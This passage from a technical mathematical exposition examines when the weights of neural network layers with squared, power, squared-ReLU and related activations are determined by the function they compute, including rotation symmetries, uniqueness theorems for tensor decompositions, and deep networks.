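We cannot tell from a fibre's dimension whether we can move continuously between any two of its points. Arjevani and colleagues answer this by counting the fibre's connected pieces. A continuous path that leaves the function unchanged joins two weight settings exactly when they lie in the same piece. The number of pieces depends on the rank of the interaction matrix B, which is its number of nonzero eigenvalues, and on the signs of those eigenvalues.

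| Interaction matrix B of the function | Connected pieces of the fibre |
|---|---|
| Rank greater than h | None, since h neurons cannot compute the function |
| Rank h, eigenvalues all of one sign | 2 |
| Rank h, with p positive and q negative eigenvalues | 4 times the number of ways to choose p neurons out of h |
| Rank less than h | 1 |

The proof for rank h starts by scaling all output weights to 1 or −1, which we can do continuously. Suppose two weight matrices W and W' compute the same function with the same scaled output weights. The rows of each matrix span the row space of B, so W' = MW for some invertible M. Since W and W' give the same B, M belongs to O(p,q). Only one M takes W to W', so this part of the fibre has the same shape as O(p,q).

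When all the signs agree, the group is O(h), which has two pieces, one containing the rotations and the other the reflections. The function 2 x1^2 + 2 x2^2 from the earlier example has such a fibre if the layer has two neurons. Swapping the neurons is a reflection, so it leads to the other piece. If we also flip the sign of one neuron, the result is a quarter turn, which we can reach by rotating gradually.

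With mixed signs, O(p,q) has four pieces. An output weight cannot change sign continuously without passing through zero, where its neuron contributes nothing and the remaining h − 1 neurons cannot produce a matrix of rank h. Each choice of which neurons have positive output weights therefore gives its own four pieces. The fibre has 8 pieces for two neurons with opposite signs, and 1,008 for ten neurons with five positive weights. Arjevani and colleagues suggest that the number of pieces can serve as a local measure of how complicated the training landscape is.

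These pieces are copies of one another under trivial symmetries. Reordering the neurons changes which ones have positive weights, and flipping the sign of a neuron's input weights moves between the pieces of the group. So when the rank is h, O(p,q) together with permutations and scalings can take any member of the fibre to any other. In Zhao and colleagues' terminology, this set of symmetries is complete, but the intertwiners alone are not.

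If B has rank less than h, the layer has at least one neuron more than it needs, and the obstacles disappear. Suppose one neuron has input weights w, a spare neuron has input weights 0, and both have output weight 1. If their input weights change to cos t · w and sin t · w, their outputs still sum to (w · x)^2 for every t. After a quarter turn, the spare neuron has input weights w and the first has 0. After a half turn, the first has −w and the spare is back at 0. A path can therefore flip the sign of a neuron's input weights or move them to another neuron. While a neuron's input weights are zero, its output weight can also move from 1 to −1 without changing the layer's output. Arjevani and colleagues combine moves of this kind to show that the whole fibre is connected.

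### Biases and linear terms

So far the neurons have had no biases. Adding them changes little, because w · x + b is a weighted sum of the inputs in x and one extra input that is always 1. The bias is the weight on that extra input, so all the earlier arguments apply with d + 1 inputs, and M must mix the biases along with the other input weights. Usevich and colleagues extend their results to networks with biases in the same way.

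For example, suppose a layer has one input x and two neurons that compute x + 1 and x − 1 before squaring, both with output weight 1. The output is 2x^2 + 2. After the 45-degree turn, the neurons compute √2 and √2 x before squaring. The first now does not depend on x and the second has no bias, but the output is still 2x^2 + 2.

The same device deals with the activation z^2 + cz, where c is a fixed number. Completing the square gives

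z^2 + cz = (z + c/2)^2 − c^2/4.

A neuron with this activation is a squared neuron with c/2 added to its bias, plus a constant. If the layer has adjustable biases, we can therefore apply M to the shifted sums z_i + c/2 and then subtract c/2 from each result. The total of the constants stays the same if we keep the output weights fixed, and otherwise an output bias can make up the difference.

Perhaps surprisingly, the rotations survive even when the layer has no biases to adjust. The output now contains c times a_1 z_1 + ... + a_h z_h as well as the weighted squares, and M has to preserve both sums. It can do so if we let the output weights change. With two neurons and output weights 1 and 1, one suitable change is

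z1' = (3 z1 − z2)/2, z2' = (z1 + 3 z2)/4, with new output weights 0.4 and 1.6.

At the point (3, 1), the new coordinates are 4 and 1.5. The weighted squares are 6.4 + 3.6 = 10, and the weighted sum is 1.6 + 2.4 = 4. These are the same totals as before, so the output is 10 + 4c for every c.

The coefficients of z1' add up to 1, as do those of z2', so M does not change the shift by c/2. In general, we can combine any small enough rotation from O(p,q) with scalings that make each row of M add up to 1. This condition fixes the scalings but leaves all h(h−1)/2 dimensions of rotation. Yet when c is not zero, the only intertwiners of z^2 + cz are the permutations, just as for the sigmoid.

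## When further outputs remove the rotations

A layer with several outputs has an interaction matrix for each of them, and a change of basis must preserve all of these matrices at once. If W has full row rank, the equation for one output becomes a system of m equations:

M^T diag(a'_k) M = diag(a_k) for every k from 1 to m.

We may choose new output weights for each output separately, but all the outputs share one M.

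The layer whose neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 shows how much a second output can matter. With a single output, neurons that compute √2 x1 and √2 x2 served equally well. Now add a second output with weights 1 and 2, so that A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The second output is

(x1 + x2)^2 + 2 (x1 − x2)^2 = 3 x1^2 − 2 x1 x2 + 3 x2^2.

Neurons that compute multiples of x1 and x2 cannot produce the term −2 x1 x2, so the function now rules them out.

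We can calculate the directions of the neurons' input weights from the function. The first interaction matrix B_1 is twice the identity, and B_2 has the rows (3, −1) and (−1, 3), so B_1^(-1) B_2 has the rows (3/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 3/2). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2. They point along the input weights of the two neurons.

In general, when h equals d and the first output uses every neuron, substituting the formula for B_k gives

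B_1^(-1) B_2 = W^(-1) diag(a_1)^(-1) diag(a_2) W.

The eigenvectors are the columns of W^(-1), and each eigenvalue is a neuron's second output weight divided by its first. Column i of W^(-1) is the input at which neuron i computes 1 and all the others compute 0. If the eigenvalues are all different, inverting the matrix of eigenvectors recovers the rows of W up to order and scale. In the example, the eigenvectors match the rows directly because the rows are perpendicular. This method is called simultaneous diagonalisation because it finds one basis in which several symmetric matrices all become diagonal.

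The method fails if the second output has weights 2 and 2. Then B_2 = 2 B_1, the product B_1^(-1) B_2 is twice the identity, and every vector is an eigenvector. The second output is always twice the first, so any rotation that preserves one preserves the other.

### Parallel output vectors

With the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the two neurons have output vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2), which point in different directions. With the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), both output vectors are (1, 2). For any number of neurons, if W has full row rank and A has no zero column, this difference determines whether the layer has nontrivial symmetries. It has only trivial ones if no two output vectors are parallel, counting opposite vectors as parallel.

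To prove this, let u_i be the output vector of neuron i, and suppose that weights W' and A' compute the same function as W and A. We can combine the m outputs into one by taking their weighted sum with coefficients c_1, ..., c_m. Neuron i then has output weight c · u_i. Since no u_i is zero, almost every choice of c makes all these weights nonzero. For such a c, the interaction matrix of the combined output has rank h, so W' = MW for some invertible M, as in the one-output case.

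Now mix the outputs a second time, with numbers g_1, ..., g_m, and compare the two mixtures through the ratios

r_i = (g · u_i) / (c · u_i).

Two neurons i and j have the same ratio only if g is perpendicular to the vector (c · u_j) u_i − (c · u_i) u_j. That vector is nonzero when u_i and u_j are not parallel, so almost every g gives h different ratios.

Let D and E be the diagonal matrices that hold the output weights of the two mixtures, and let D' and E' hold those of the new layer. The system of equations gives M^T D' M = D and M^T E' M = E. Inverting the first equation and multiplying it by the second removes M^T:

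D^(-1) E = M^(-1) (D'^(-1) E') M.

So M turns one diagonal matrix into another. If r'_i are the diagonal entries of D'^(-1) E', multiplying by M on the left gives, entry by entry,

M_ij r_j = r'_i M_ij.

An entry M_ij can be nonzero only if r_j = r'_i. Because the r_j are all different, each row of M has at most one nonzero entry. M is invertible, so it is a permutation times a scaling, as for an intertwiner.

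The same calculation applies when some neurons have parallel output vectors. These neurons have the same ratio, and M can mix them with one another but not with neurons outside their group. If the output vectors in a group are s_1 v, s_2 v and so on, the group contributes v times the number s_1 z_1^2 + s_2 z_2^2 + ..., as a one-output layer would. Group j therefore keeps its own O(p_j, q_j), where p_j and q_j count the positive and negative multipliers in the group. A one-output layer is the case with a single group.

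A group of size h_j has h_j(h_j − 1)/2 independent directions of rotation. For a hundred neurons, this gives 4,950 directions if all the output vectors are parallel, 450 if they form ten groups of ten, 50 if they form fifty pairs, and none if no two are parallel. The rank of A does not determine this number. A readout with two rows can give a hundred neurons output vectors of which no two are parallel, while a readout of rank 50 can still contain parallel pairs.

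If we choose A at random and it has at least two rows, the probability that any two of its columns are exactly parallel is zero. Rotations are therefore common in squared layers with one output but rare in those with more, at least when W has full row rank.

### Almost parallel output vectors

Exactness makes the theorem fragile in practice. Take W = I and let A have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + e), where e is a small positive number. The output vectors are not parallel, so no rotation is a symmetry apart from those that merely reorder the neurons or flip signs. But suppose we rotate the neurons by an angle t anyway and leave A unchanged. The first output stays the same. The second is |x|^2 + e z_2^2, so it changes only through its last term. If the input x lies at an angle φ from the first axis, then z_2 was |x| sin φ and becomes |x| sin(φ + t), and the change is

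e |x|^2 (sin^2(φ + t) − sin^2 φ) = e |x|^2 sin t sin(2φ + t).

This is at most e |sin t| |x|^2 in size. For e = 0.01 and a 45-degree turn, the turn changes the second output by at most about 0.7 per cent for any input. If we refit the output weights after the turn, the largest error falls to e |sin 2t| |x|^2 / 2, which is 0.5 per cent of |x|^2 in this example.

A training loss would change even less. If the layer fits its targets exactly before the rotation, the squared error afterwards is at most e^2 sin^2 t |x|^4, and e^2 is 0.0001 in the example. The loss is therefore nearly flat in the direction of the rotation, and would be exactly flat if the readout were exactly parallel.

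Recovering the neurons from the function also becomes more sensitive to error. The eigenvalues of B_1^(-1) B_2 are now 1 and 1.01, so close that a small error in B_2 can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. For example, adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries of B_2 rotates them by 22.5 degrees.

When a layer has few outputs and many neurons, some output vectors have to be almost parallel. With two outputs and a hundred neurons, for example, the directions of the output vectors divide 180 degrees into gaps that average 1.8 degrees. If two neighbouring vectors have length 1 and are 1.8 degrees apart, rotating their neurons changes the outputs by at most about 3 per cent of z_i^2 + z_j^2. A layer with two outputs can therefore have many approximate rotations even if it has no exact ones.

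### More neurons than inputs

When h is greater than d, W cannot have full row rank and the theorem no longer applies. Consider two inputs, three neurons that compute x1, x2 and x1 + x2, and a readout that passes on each square as a separate output. The output vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are as far from parallel as they can be. Yet for every nonzero c,

(x1 + x2)^2 = (x1 + c x2)^2 / c + (1 − 1/c) x1^2 + (1 − c) x2^2.

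The three squares span all quadratic functions of two inputs, so the readout can build any other square out of them. The third neuron can therefore compute x1 + c x2 instead (x1 − x2 for c = −1), and the readout can compensate.

For such layers we can use results about tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. We stack the m interaction matrices into a tensor whose entry (k, i, j) is the entry (i, j) of B_k. Each neuron contributes one term, whose entry (k, i, j) is the product of entry k of its output vector and entries i and j of its input weights. The tensor is the sum of these h terms. The function determines the neurons, up to trivial symmetries, exactly when the tensor has only one decomposition of this kind. Researchers in signal processing studied this question before it was applied to neural networks, because their terms stand for separate sources in a mixed signal and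 can be interpreted only if the decomposition is unique.

The best-known guarantee is Kruskal's theorem, which Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, take as their starting point. It uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number k such that every choice of k columns is linearly independent. If k_W is the Kruskal rank of W^T, whose columns are the neurons' input weights, and k_A is that of A, then the decomposition is unique whenever

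2 k_W + k_A ≥ 2h + 2.

When W has full row rank, k_W equals h and the condition reduces to k_A ≥ 2. That holds exactly when A has no zero column and no two parallel columns, so for two or more neurons Kruskal's theorem includes the theorem proved above as a special case. It also covers some layers with more neurons than inputs. For example, with three inputs, four neurons and four outputs, generic weights have k_W = 3 and k_A = 4, so the condition holds with both sides equal to 10.

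Usevich and colleagues extend this to neurons that raise their weighted sums to any power r. For generic weights and at least two inputs and neurons, a layer is globally identifiable if

r ≥ (2h − min(m, h)) / (min(h, d) − 1).

For r = 2 this is Kruskal's condition again, with generic Kruskal ranks. The paper's running example has three inputs, two neurons and two outputs. The right-hand side is 2/1 = 2, which r = 2 just meets, so the function determines the weights whenever A is invertible and W has full row rank. With one output the right-hand side would be 3, and the square would not meet it. Adding the second output raises the number of weights from 8 to 10 and the dimension of the set of functions from 5 to 8. The fibre therefore shrinks from three dimensions to two, both of which come from scaling.

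### Counting dimensions with several outputs

Kruskal's condition is sufficient, but many layers that fail it may still be identifiable. A cruder test compares the number of weights with the number of output coefficients. A squared layer has h(d + m) weights, of which h only set scales, and its m outputs have m d(d + 1)/2 coefficients in total. If h(d + m − 1) exceeds the number of coefficients, the fibre must contain more than the scalings.

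Algebraic geometers call the set of functions that an architecture can compute, together with their limits, its neurovariety. They ask whether its dimension equals the expected dimension, which is the smaller of the two numbers just compared. If its dimension is lower, the neurovariety is defective. For example, the layer with three inputs, two neurons and one output has a defective neurovariety because its rotation removes one dimension.

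*Secant varieties of Segre-Veronese varieties P^m x P^n embedded by O(1,2)* (Abo and Brambilla, 2008) proves that squared layers with several outputs have no defects at many widths. With two outputs, no case is defective. Combined with the count, this means that a two-output squared layer is finitely identifiable exactly when it has no more neurons than inputs.

With three outputs there are exceptions, the smallest of which has four inputs and five neurons. The count gives 30 for both numbers, so we would expect each function to have finitely many sets of neurons. But the set of functions has dimension less than 30, and generic weights belong to a continuous family that computes the same function. This freedom does not come from the grouping rule, because it exists even when no two output vectors are parallel.

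No complete list of such exceptions exists for larger numbers of outputs. Blomenhofer and Casarotti improved the known bounds in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (2023). According to *Secant varieties of Segre-Veronese varieties P^m×P^n embedded by O(1,2) are non-defective* (2025), they ruled out defects outside a small interval of widths. The 2025 paper deals with layers that have at least four outputs and far more inputs than the cube of the number of outputs.

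### A layer of realistic size

In transformers, an MLP layer often has four times as many neurons as inputs, for example 512 inputs, 2,048 neurons and 512 outputs. If these were squared neurons, would the layer's function determine them?

Kruskal's theorem does not settle whether this layer's outputs remove the rotations, because it requires the three Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 4,098, and the generic ranks add up to only 1,536. In the form that Usevich and colleagues give, the condition would require neurons that use at least the eighth power instead of the square. Counting dimensions does not rule out that the outputs remove the rotations, since the outputs have 67,239,936 coefficients, about 32 times the layer's 2,095,104 weight dimensions after we remove the scalings.

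Domanov and De Lathauwer prove stronger uniqueness results for generic tensors with this symmetry, but at 512 inputs and 512 outputs these cover only up to 991 neurons, compared with 767 for Kruskal's condition. For 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons, their bounds guarantee uniqueness with at least 1,601 outputs.

In *The Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem for Neurovarieties*, Massarenti and Mella (2025) prove global identifiability for networks with several outputs, but only when every hidden layer of width h uses at least the power 2h − 1. A layer of 2,048 neurons would need at least the 4,095th power. Even two neurons need at least the cube, so the theorem never applies to squares.

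Abo and Brambilla's result settles the weaker question of finite identifiability if we apply it to only some of the outputs. For 512 inputs and nine outputs, it gives the expected dimension for up to 2,272 neurons, more than the 2,048 in this layer. (Eight outputs would have too few coefficients.) Any other weights that reproduce the full layer also reproduce its first nine outputs, so W has only finitely many alternatives beyond the trivial ones. Usevich and colleagues show that the squared neurons of a finitely identifiable layer are linearly independent, so each choice of W also fixes the readout. A generic squared layer of this size therefore has no continuous symmetries except scaling.

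| Result | Guarantee for generic weights | Neurons covered at 512 inputs and 512 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition | One set of neurons | Up to 767 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | One set of neurons | Up to 991 |
| Abo and Brambilla, applied to 257 of the outputs | Finitely many sets | Up to 33,024 |
| Counting alone | None, but more neurons cannot be identifiable | 65,728 |

The number of alternatives is finite, but it is less certain that there is only one. *From non Defectivity to Identifiability* (2019) derives uniqueness from the absence of defects for several families of tensors. *Non-defectivity of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2024) does the same for its own cases, using a later theorem by Massarenti and Mella, but leaves open the classification of cases in which a degree is 1 or 2, as in squared layers. If the conditions of that theorem hold at these widths, Abo and Brambilla's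 dimensions would give global identifiability too. This matters little for rotations, because a finite set of alternatives cannot contain a continuous family. But even one extra alternative would make it ambiguous which neurons to read off the function.

### Deep networks

In a deep network, a neuron's output vector lists its weights into the next layer, so the width of that layer matters in the same way as the number of outputs did. If the weights into and out of any one hidden layer can be varied continuously without changing the function they compute, then the whole network also has a continuous family of weights that compute the same function.

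Usevich and colleagues prove a partial converse, which they call the localization theorem. They treat each hidden layer as a separate small network with that layer's neurons. Its number of outputs is the next layer's width, and its number of inputs is the smallest earlier width, counting the deep network's inputs. If all these small networks are finitely identifiable, the deep network is too. The narrowest earlier layer matters because everything that reaches later layers has passed through it.

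For squared neurons, this result covers every network with at least two outputs whose widths never increase, which settles a conjecture by Finkel, Rodriguez, Wu and Yahl. With a single output, the last hidden layer must use at least the cube, because a last hidden layer of squared neurons can always be rotated, however deep the network is. The earlier layers can still use the square.

A layer of one neuron in the middle of a network has a similar effect. Massarenti and Mella mention a squared network with widths 3, 2, 1 and 2. Its two outputs are multiples of each other, because both depend only on the one neuron before them. The first hidden layer feeds only into that neuron, so its two neurons can rotate even though the network has two outputs.

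Widths can also grow again after a narrow layer. If the narrowest layer has eight neurons, the simple form of the condition allows later squared layers of up to 14 neurons. Usevich and colleagues note that stronger uniqueness results raise the limit to 28. Beyond 36 neurons, identifiability is impossible, because quadratic functions of eight variables have only 36 coefficients.

The localization theorem concerns generic weights and promises only finitely many alternatives. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that generic weights have no alternatives at all, but they also give an example of special weights that do. The network has two inputs, two squared hidden layers of two neurons each, and the outputs

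(x1^2 + x2^2)^2 and (x1^2 − x2^2)^2.

In one version, the first-layer neurons compute x1 and x2 before squaring, and the second layer forms x1^2 + x2^2 and x1^2 − x2^2 before squaring. In the other, the first-layer neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 before squaring. The second layer then forms x1^2 + x2^2 and 2 x1 x2, squares both, and subtracts the second square from the first to get the second output. Apart from scale, the first layers differ by a 45-degree rotation.

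Each hidden layer in either version, taken separately, is identifiable with the weights on either side of it. The second output vector of the first layer does not preserve a product term, but the later layer can compensate for the difference by squaring. Rotations between 0 and 45 degrees do not work because they would give (x1^2 − x2^2)^2 terms with odd powers of the new first-layer sums, which squared neurons cannot produce.

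### Finding the symmetries of given weights

For a squared layer whose W has full row rank, we can find the exact rotations by comparing the columns of A in pairs. If we know only the function, we can take two random mixtures of its outputs, as in the proof, and compute the eigenvalues of one mixture's interaction matrix relative to the other's. Each repeated eigenvalue corresponds to a group of neurons that can rotate among themselves.

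A more general test for other layers uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the function's coefficients with respect to the weights. Moving the weights in a direction that the Jacobian maps to zero leaves the function unchanged to first order. Rescaling accounts for one such independent direction per hidden neuron, and any that remain are candidates for further symmetries. At generic weights, the Jacobian's rank equals the dimension of the set of functions, so the rank also determines whether an architecture without biases is finitely identifiable under the criterion of Usevich and colleagues.

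A layer with W = I, two neurons and two outputs has eight weights, so a rank of 6 means that only the scalings remain:

| Rows of A | Rank of the Jacobian | Directions beyond scaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) | 6 | 0, but one is nearly flat |

When we record the function by the entries of B_1 and B_2, the smallest nonzero singular value in the last row is about 0.005. This value measures how strongly the function responds to the direction that changes it least, excluding directions that don't change it at all. A program that treats values below 0.01 as zero would wrongly report a rotation.

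Massarenti and Mella provide software that computes the rank at random integer weights, and use such computations to find hidden freedom in deep networks. One of their examples, a network with cubic activations and widths 4, 16, 10 and 1, has a set of functions with eight dimensions fewer than expected. The shortfall arises at the first hidden layer. The weights into and out of that layer have 208 dimensions after accounting for scaling, but the ten cubic functions of four inputs that they produce have only 200 coefficients.

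At particular weights, the Jacobian can also give too high a count of the directions in which the weights can change without altering the function. If a squared neuron has output weight 1 and input weights 0, small changes to its input weights have no first-order effect, because the derivative of a square at zero is zero, but any change to those weights still alters the function.

In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) try to learn whole symmetries instead of single directions. They prove that a smooth, connected group of weight changes preserves the loss if and only if its starting directions have no first-order effect on the loss at any weight setting. They train a neural network to propose weight changes, and penalise it when the changes alter the outputs, do not combine consistently or barely move the weights. The method recovered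 changes of basis in linear networks and positive rescalings in ReLU networks.

Many of the symmetries it finds hold only for a particular batch of inputs. If a layer has more than k neurons and the batch has k inputs, we can change one neuron and usually restore the outputs on the batch by adjusting the output weights of k others. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues learned such a change for a fixed passage of 16 tokens. A random change of similar size altered the model's outputs on that passage about 129 times as much. In a small sigmoid network, however, changes of this kind had much larger effects on new inputs than on the original batch.

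The same thing can happen in a squared layer with W = I and a readout with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which allows no rotation except those that flip signs. Turning the neurons clockwise by about 36.9 degrees moves the hidden point for the input (3, 1) to (3, −1). The squares are the same, so the outputs stay at 10 and 11. But at the input (1, 0), the second output rises from 1 to 1.36. To exclude such coincidences, we need enough inputs to determine every coefficient of a quadratic function. Three suitably chosen inputs suffice for this layer, but a layer with 512 inputs needs 131,328.

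## Which other activations and products allow rotations

Whether the neurons of a one-output layer can rotate depends on the second derivative of the activation function. Take a layer with activation σ, nonzero output weights and a W with full row rank. If we can mix its weighted sums by M without changing the output, then some new output weights satisfy

a'_1 σ((Mz)_1) + ... + a'_h σ((Mz)_h) = a_1 σ(z_1) + ... + a_h σ(z_h) for every z.

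Differentiate both sides with respect to z_j and then z_k, for two different neurons j and k. Each term on the right depends on only one coordinate, so the right side becomes zero:

a'_1 M_1j M_1k σ''((Mz)_1) + ... + a'_h M_hj M_hk σ''((Mz)_h) = 0.

Because M is invertible, we can vary one of the numbers (Mz)_i while the others stay fixed. Only term i changes and the total stays zero, so either a'_i M_ij M_ik is zero or σ'' is constant. Every new output weight a'_i is nonzero because the output depends on all h coordinates. So if σ'' is not constant, each row of M has only one nonzero entry, and M only reorders and rescales the neurons. If σ'' is a nonzero constant, dividing it out leaves the cancellation condition for squared neurons.

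Godfrey and colleagues used the same argument for intertwiners, but with the first derivative instead of the second. A constant first derivative means that σ is linear, and a constant second derivative means that it is at most quadratic. Tanh, the sigmoid and GELU are neither linear nor quadratic, so no choice of output weights makes the mixed terms cancel. ReLU has no second derivative at zero because its slope jumps there. The output of a ReLU layer therefore has a crease wherever one of the weighted sums is zero, and a rotation would move the creases.

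### Powers above two

The second derivative of z^r is a multiple of z^(r−2), which varies with z when r is 3 or more. For example, the 45-degree rotation changes z1^4 + z2^4 into (z1^4 + 6 z1^2 z2^2 + z2^4)/2. At the point (3, 1), the output falls from 82 to 68.

*Geometric Complexity Theory* (2013) gives another proof for sums of equal powers, using the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. For z1^r + ... + zh^r, this determinant is a multiple of (z1 z2 ... zh)^(r−2). A symmetry can change the determinant only by a constant factor, and a polynomial has only one factorisation, so the symmetry must send each coordinate to a multiple of some coordinate. The multipliers must be r-th roots of unity, which are numbers whose r-th power is 1. The only real ones are 1 when r is odd, and 1 and −1 when r is even. When r is 2, the determinant is a constant, so it has no factors that identify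 the axes.

Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. M has h^2 entries. A sum of squares imposes only h(h+1)/2 equations on them, one for each coefficient, which is too few to determine every entry when h is at least 2. A sum of cubes imposes h(h+1)(h+2)/6 equations, which is always at least h^2.

A quadratic function has many diagonalisations because we can choose its first neuron almost freely. For any number t, subtracting (x1 + t x2)^2 / (1 + t^2) from x1^2 + x2^2 leaves (t x1 − x2)^2 / (1 + t^2), which is again a single square, so a second neuron can compute it. Cubes don't allow this choice. For example, subtracting a nonzero multiple of (x1 + 2 x2)^3 from x1^3 + x2^3 never leaves a single cube.

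These arguments apply only when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. For powers of 3 or more, a result by Arjevani and colleagues also covers wider layers, as long as the width is below a limit. This limit is usually the number of coefficients in the polynomial divided by the number of inputs, rounded up. A cubic function of ten inputs has 220 coefficients, so the limit is 22 and the result covers up to 21 neurons. For fourth powers with ten inputs, it covers up to 71.

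The proposition excludes three sizes: sixth powers with three inputs and nine neurons, fourth powers with four inputs and eight neurons, and cubes with six inputs and nine neurons. It relies on a theorem that Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven completed in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* (2015) by settling the case of cubes. They show that a typical function of each excluded size has exactly two sets of neurons, if we allow complex weights. So the neurons cannot rotate even at these sizes, although we cannot tell from the function which of the two sets a network contains.

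As printed, the proposition also covers four sizes for which it is false:

| Power | Inputs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

These are the isolated exceptions to the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem. In the first row, the weights have 15 dimensions after we remove the scalings, and the polynomial has 15 coefficients, but the functions the network can compute fill fewer than 15 dimensions, so each function must be computed by a continuous family of weights. In all four cases, the limit in the theorem of Chiantini and colleagues is one neuron lower, so the proposition is wrong only in how it states its limit.

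When the number of coefficients is an exact multiple of the number of inputs, a layer whose width equals the quotient usually has finitely many possible sets of neurons, but rarely only one. The survey *The Hitchhiker Guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) lists three known cases with a unique set, including cubes with four inputs and five neurons, and reports a proof by Galuppi and Mella that there are no others. Any wider layer has continuous freedom. With two inputs, for instance, the cubes of any four weighted sums can produce every cubic function, provided no two sums are multiples of each other. The readout of a four-neuron layer can therefore compensate when we change the neurons' directions.

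### Squared ReLU

Among activations related to the square, squared ReLU matters most in practice. *Primer* (2021), a search for more efficient transformers, found that the most effective change was replacing ReLU with squared ReLU. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses squared ReLU in its mixture-of-experts layers. Its successor Lightning, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), started from Nano's base weights and kept most of its settings, so it presumably uses squared ReLU too.

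We can split squared ReLU into a part that allows rotations and a part that does not:

ReLU(z)^2 = (z^2 + z|z|) / 2.

Summed over the neurons of a one-output layer, the z^2 terms give half of x^T B x, where B is the interaction matrix, so they depend on the neurons only through B. But the second derivative of z|z| jumps from −2 to 2 at zero, so the second derivative of ReLU(z)^2 jumps from 0 to 2. When the input crosses the hyperplane w_i · x = 0, neuron i switches on or off, and the layer's matrix of second derivatives changes by 2 a_i w_i w_i^T. We can find the direction of w_i, up to sign, from the position of this jump.

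This works at any width. With two or more inputs, almost every choice of weights gives each neuron its own hyperplane. Any other h neurons that compute the same function must switch at the same h hyperplanes, one neuron at each. Only the signs remain uncertain, because a neuron with weights w and a produces the same jump as one with −w and −a. The outputs of these two neurons differ by a z^2, so flipping a set of neurons preserves the function only if their terms a_i z_i^2 add up to zero. For almost all weights, no set of neurons meets this condition.

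A squared-ReLU layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 neurons and a single output thus generically has only trivial symmetries. For plain squares of the same width, it was unsettled whether the neurons are unique even with 512 outputs. Each expert in Lightning has fewer neurons (1,856) than inputs (2,688). With 2,688 outputs, a layer of that size would normally have no exact rotations even if its neurons computed plain squares.

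The argument works only if there are inputs on both sides of each hyperplane. Suppose two squared-ReLU neurons both have output weight 1. The 45-degree turn preserves the output at the hidden point (3, 1), because both coordinates stay positive. But it moves (1, 3) to (−√2, 2√2), where the first neuron is off, and the output falls from 10 to 8. If both neurons were active on all the data before and after the turn, the two layers would give the same outputs on that data.

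There is one exact exception. Two neurons with opposite input weights and equal output vectors add up to a plain square:

ReLU(w · x)^2 + ReLU(−w · x)^2 = (w · x)^2.

If two squared-ReLU neurons have opposite input vectors and the same output vector, the jumps in their second derivatives cancel, and the pair behaves as one squared neuron. We can rotate several such pairs among themselves if their output vectors are parallel and the two members of each pair stay opposite. A hundred neurons that form fifty such pairs in a one-output layer have 1,225 directions of rotation, about a quarter as many as a hundred squared neurons. If the two output weights of a pair are 1 and 1.01, the remaining jump is about a hundredth as large as that of a single neuron.

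### Why general uniqueness theorems exclude polynomials

Some theorems recover the neurons of networks with smooth activations at any width. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves one for wider networks that compute the same function as the smallest network that fits it exactly. It assumes that the smallest network's weights are unique up to the order of the neurons. The wider network can then contain only two kinds of neurons. Some are copies of the original neurons, and the output vectors of each neuron's copies add up to that neuron's original output vector. The rest form groups in which the neurons have identical input weights and their output vectors sum to zero.

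The theorem requires σ to have derivatives of every order and σ(0) to be nonzero. Infinitely many even-order derivatives of σ and infinitely many odd-order ones must also be nonzero at zero. No polynomial qualifies, because all derivatives of order higher than the polynomial's degree are zero.

A power series shows why such a condition helps. Expanding σ around zero, we find that the part of the output with degree n is a multiple of

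a_1 (w_1 · x)^n + ... + a_h (w_h · x)^n.

If the n-th derivative of σ is nonzero at zero, the function determines this sum. For large n, the neurons with the largest weighted sums dominate, so we can identify the neurons one after another. Using both even and odd n, we can also distinguish w from −w. With the activation z^2, the function determines only the sum for n = 2, and with a polynomial of higher degree it still determines only finitely many sums. For a fixed number of inputs, these sums have a fixed number of coefficients, so a wide enough layer can produce the same coefficients with many different sets of weights.

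An activation that fails the condition does not necessarily allow rotations. Şimşek and colleagues point out that the sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, also fail it and need additional invariances. For example, the sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), which relates a neuron to the same neuron with its input negated but doesn't mix it with other neurons.

They also tested the theorem on an activation that meets the condition, the sum of a softplus and a sigmoid. They generated data with a network of four neurons and trained 50 networks of ten neurons on it. All 50 reached a loss below 10^(−16), and each of their 500 neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose contributions cancel out. In contrast, a one-output network of squared neurons could fit data from another such network just as well even if none of its neurons shared a direction with an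 original neuron.

With other activations, spare neurons allow the weights to change continuously without changing the network's output, whereas squared neurons can rotate even when the layer has no spare neurons. By the same paper's count, a minimal network with three neurons has six isolated weight settings, one for each ordering of the neurons, and adding a fourth neuron joins them into a connected set made of 60 flat pieces. We move along these pieces by splitting a neuron into copies or by changing the input weights of neurons whose outputs cancel.

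### Bilinear units

A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, p = u · x and q = v · x. Every such product is a difference of two squares:

pq = ((p + q)/2)^2 − ((p − q)/2)^2.

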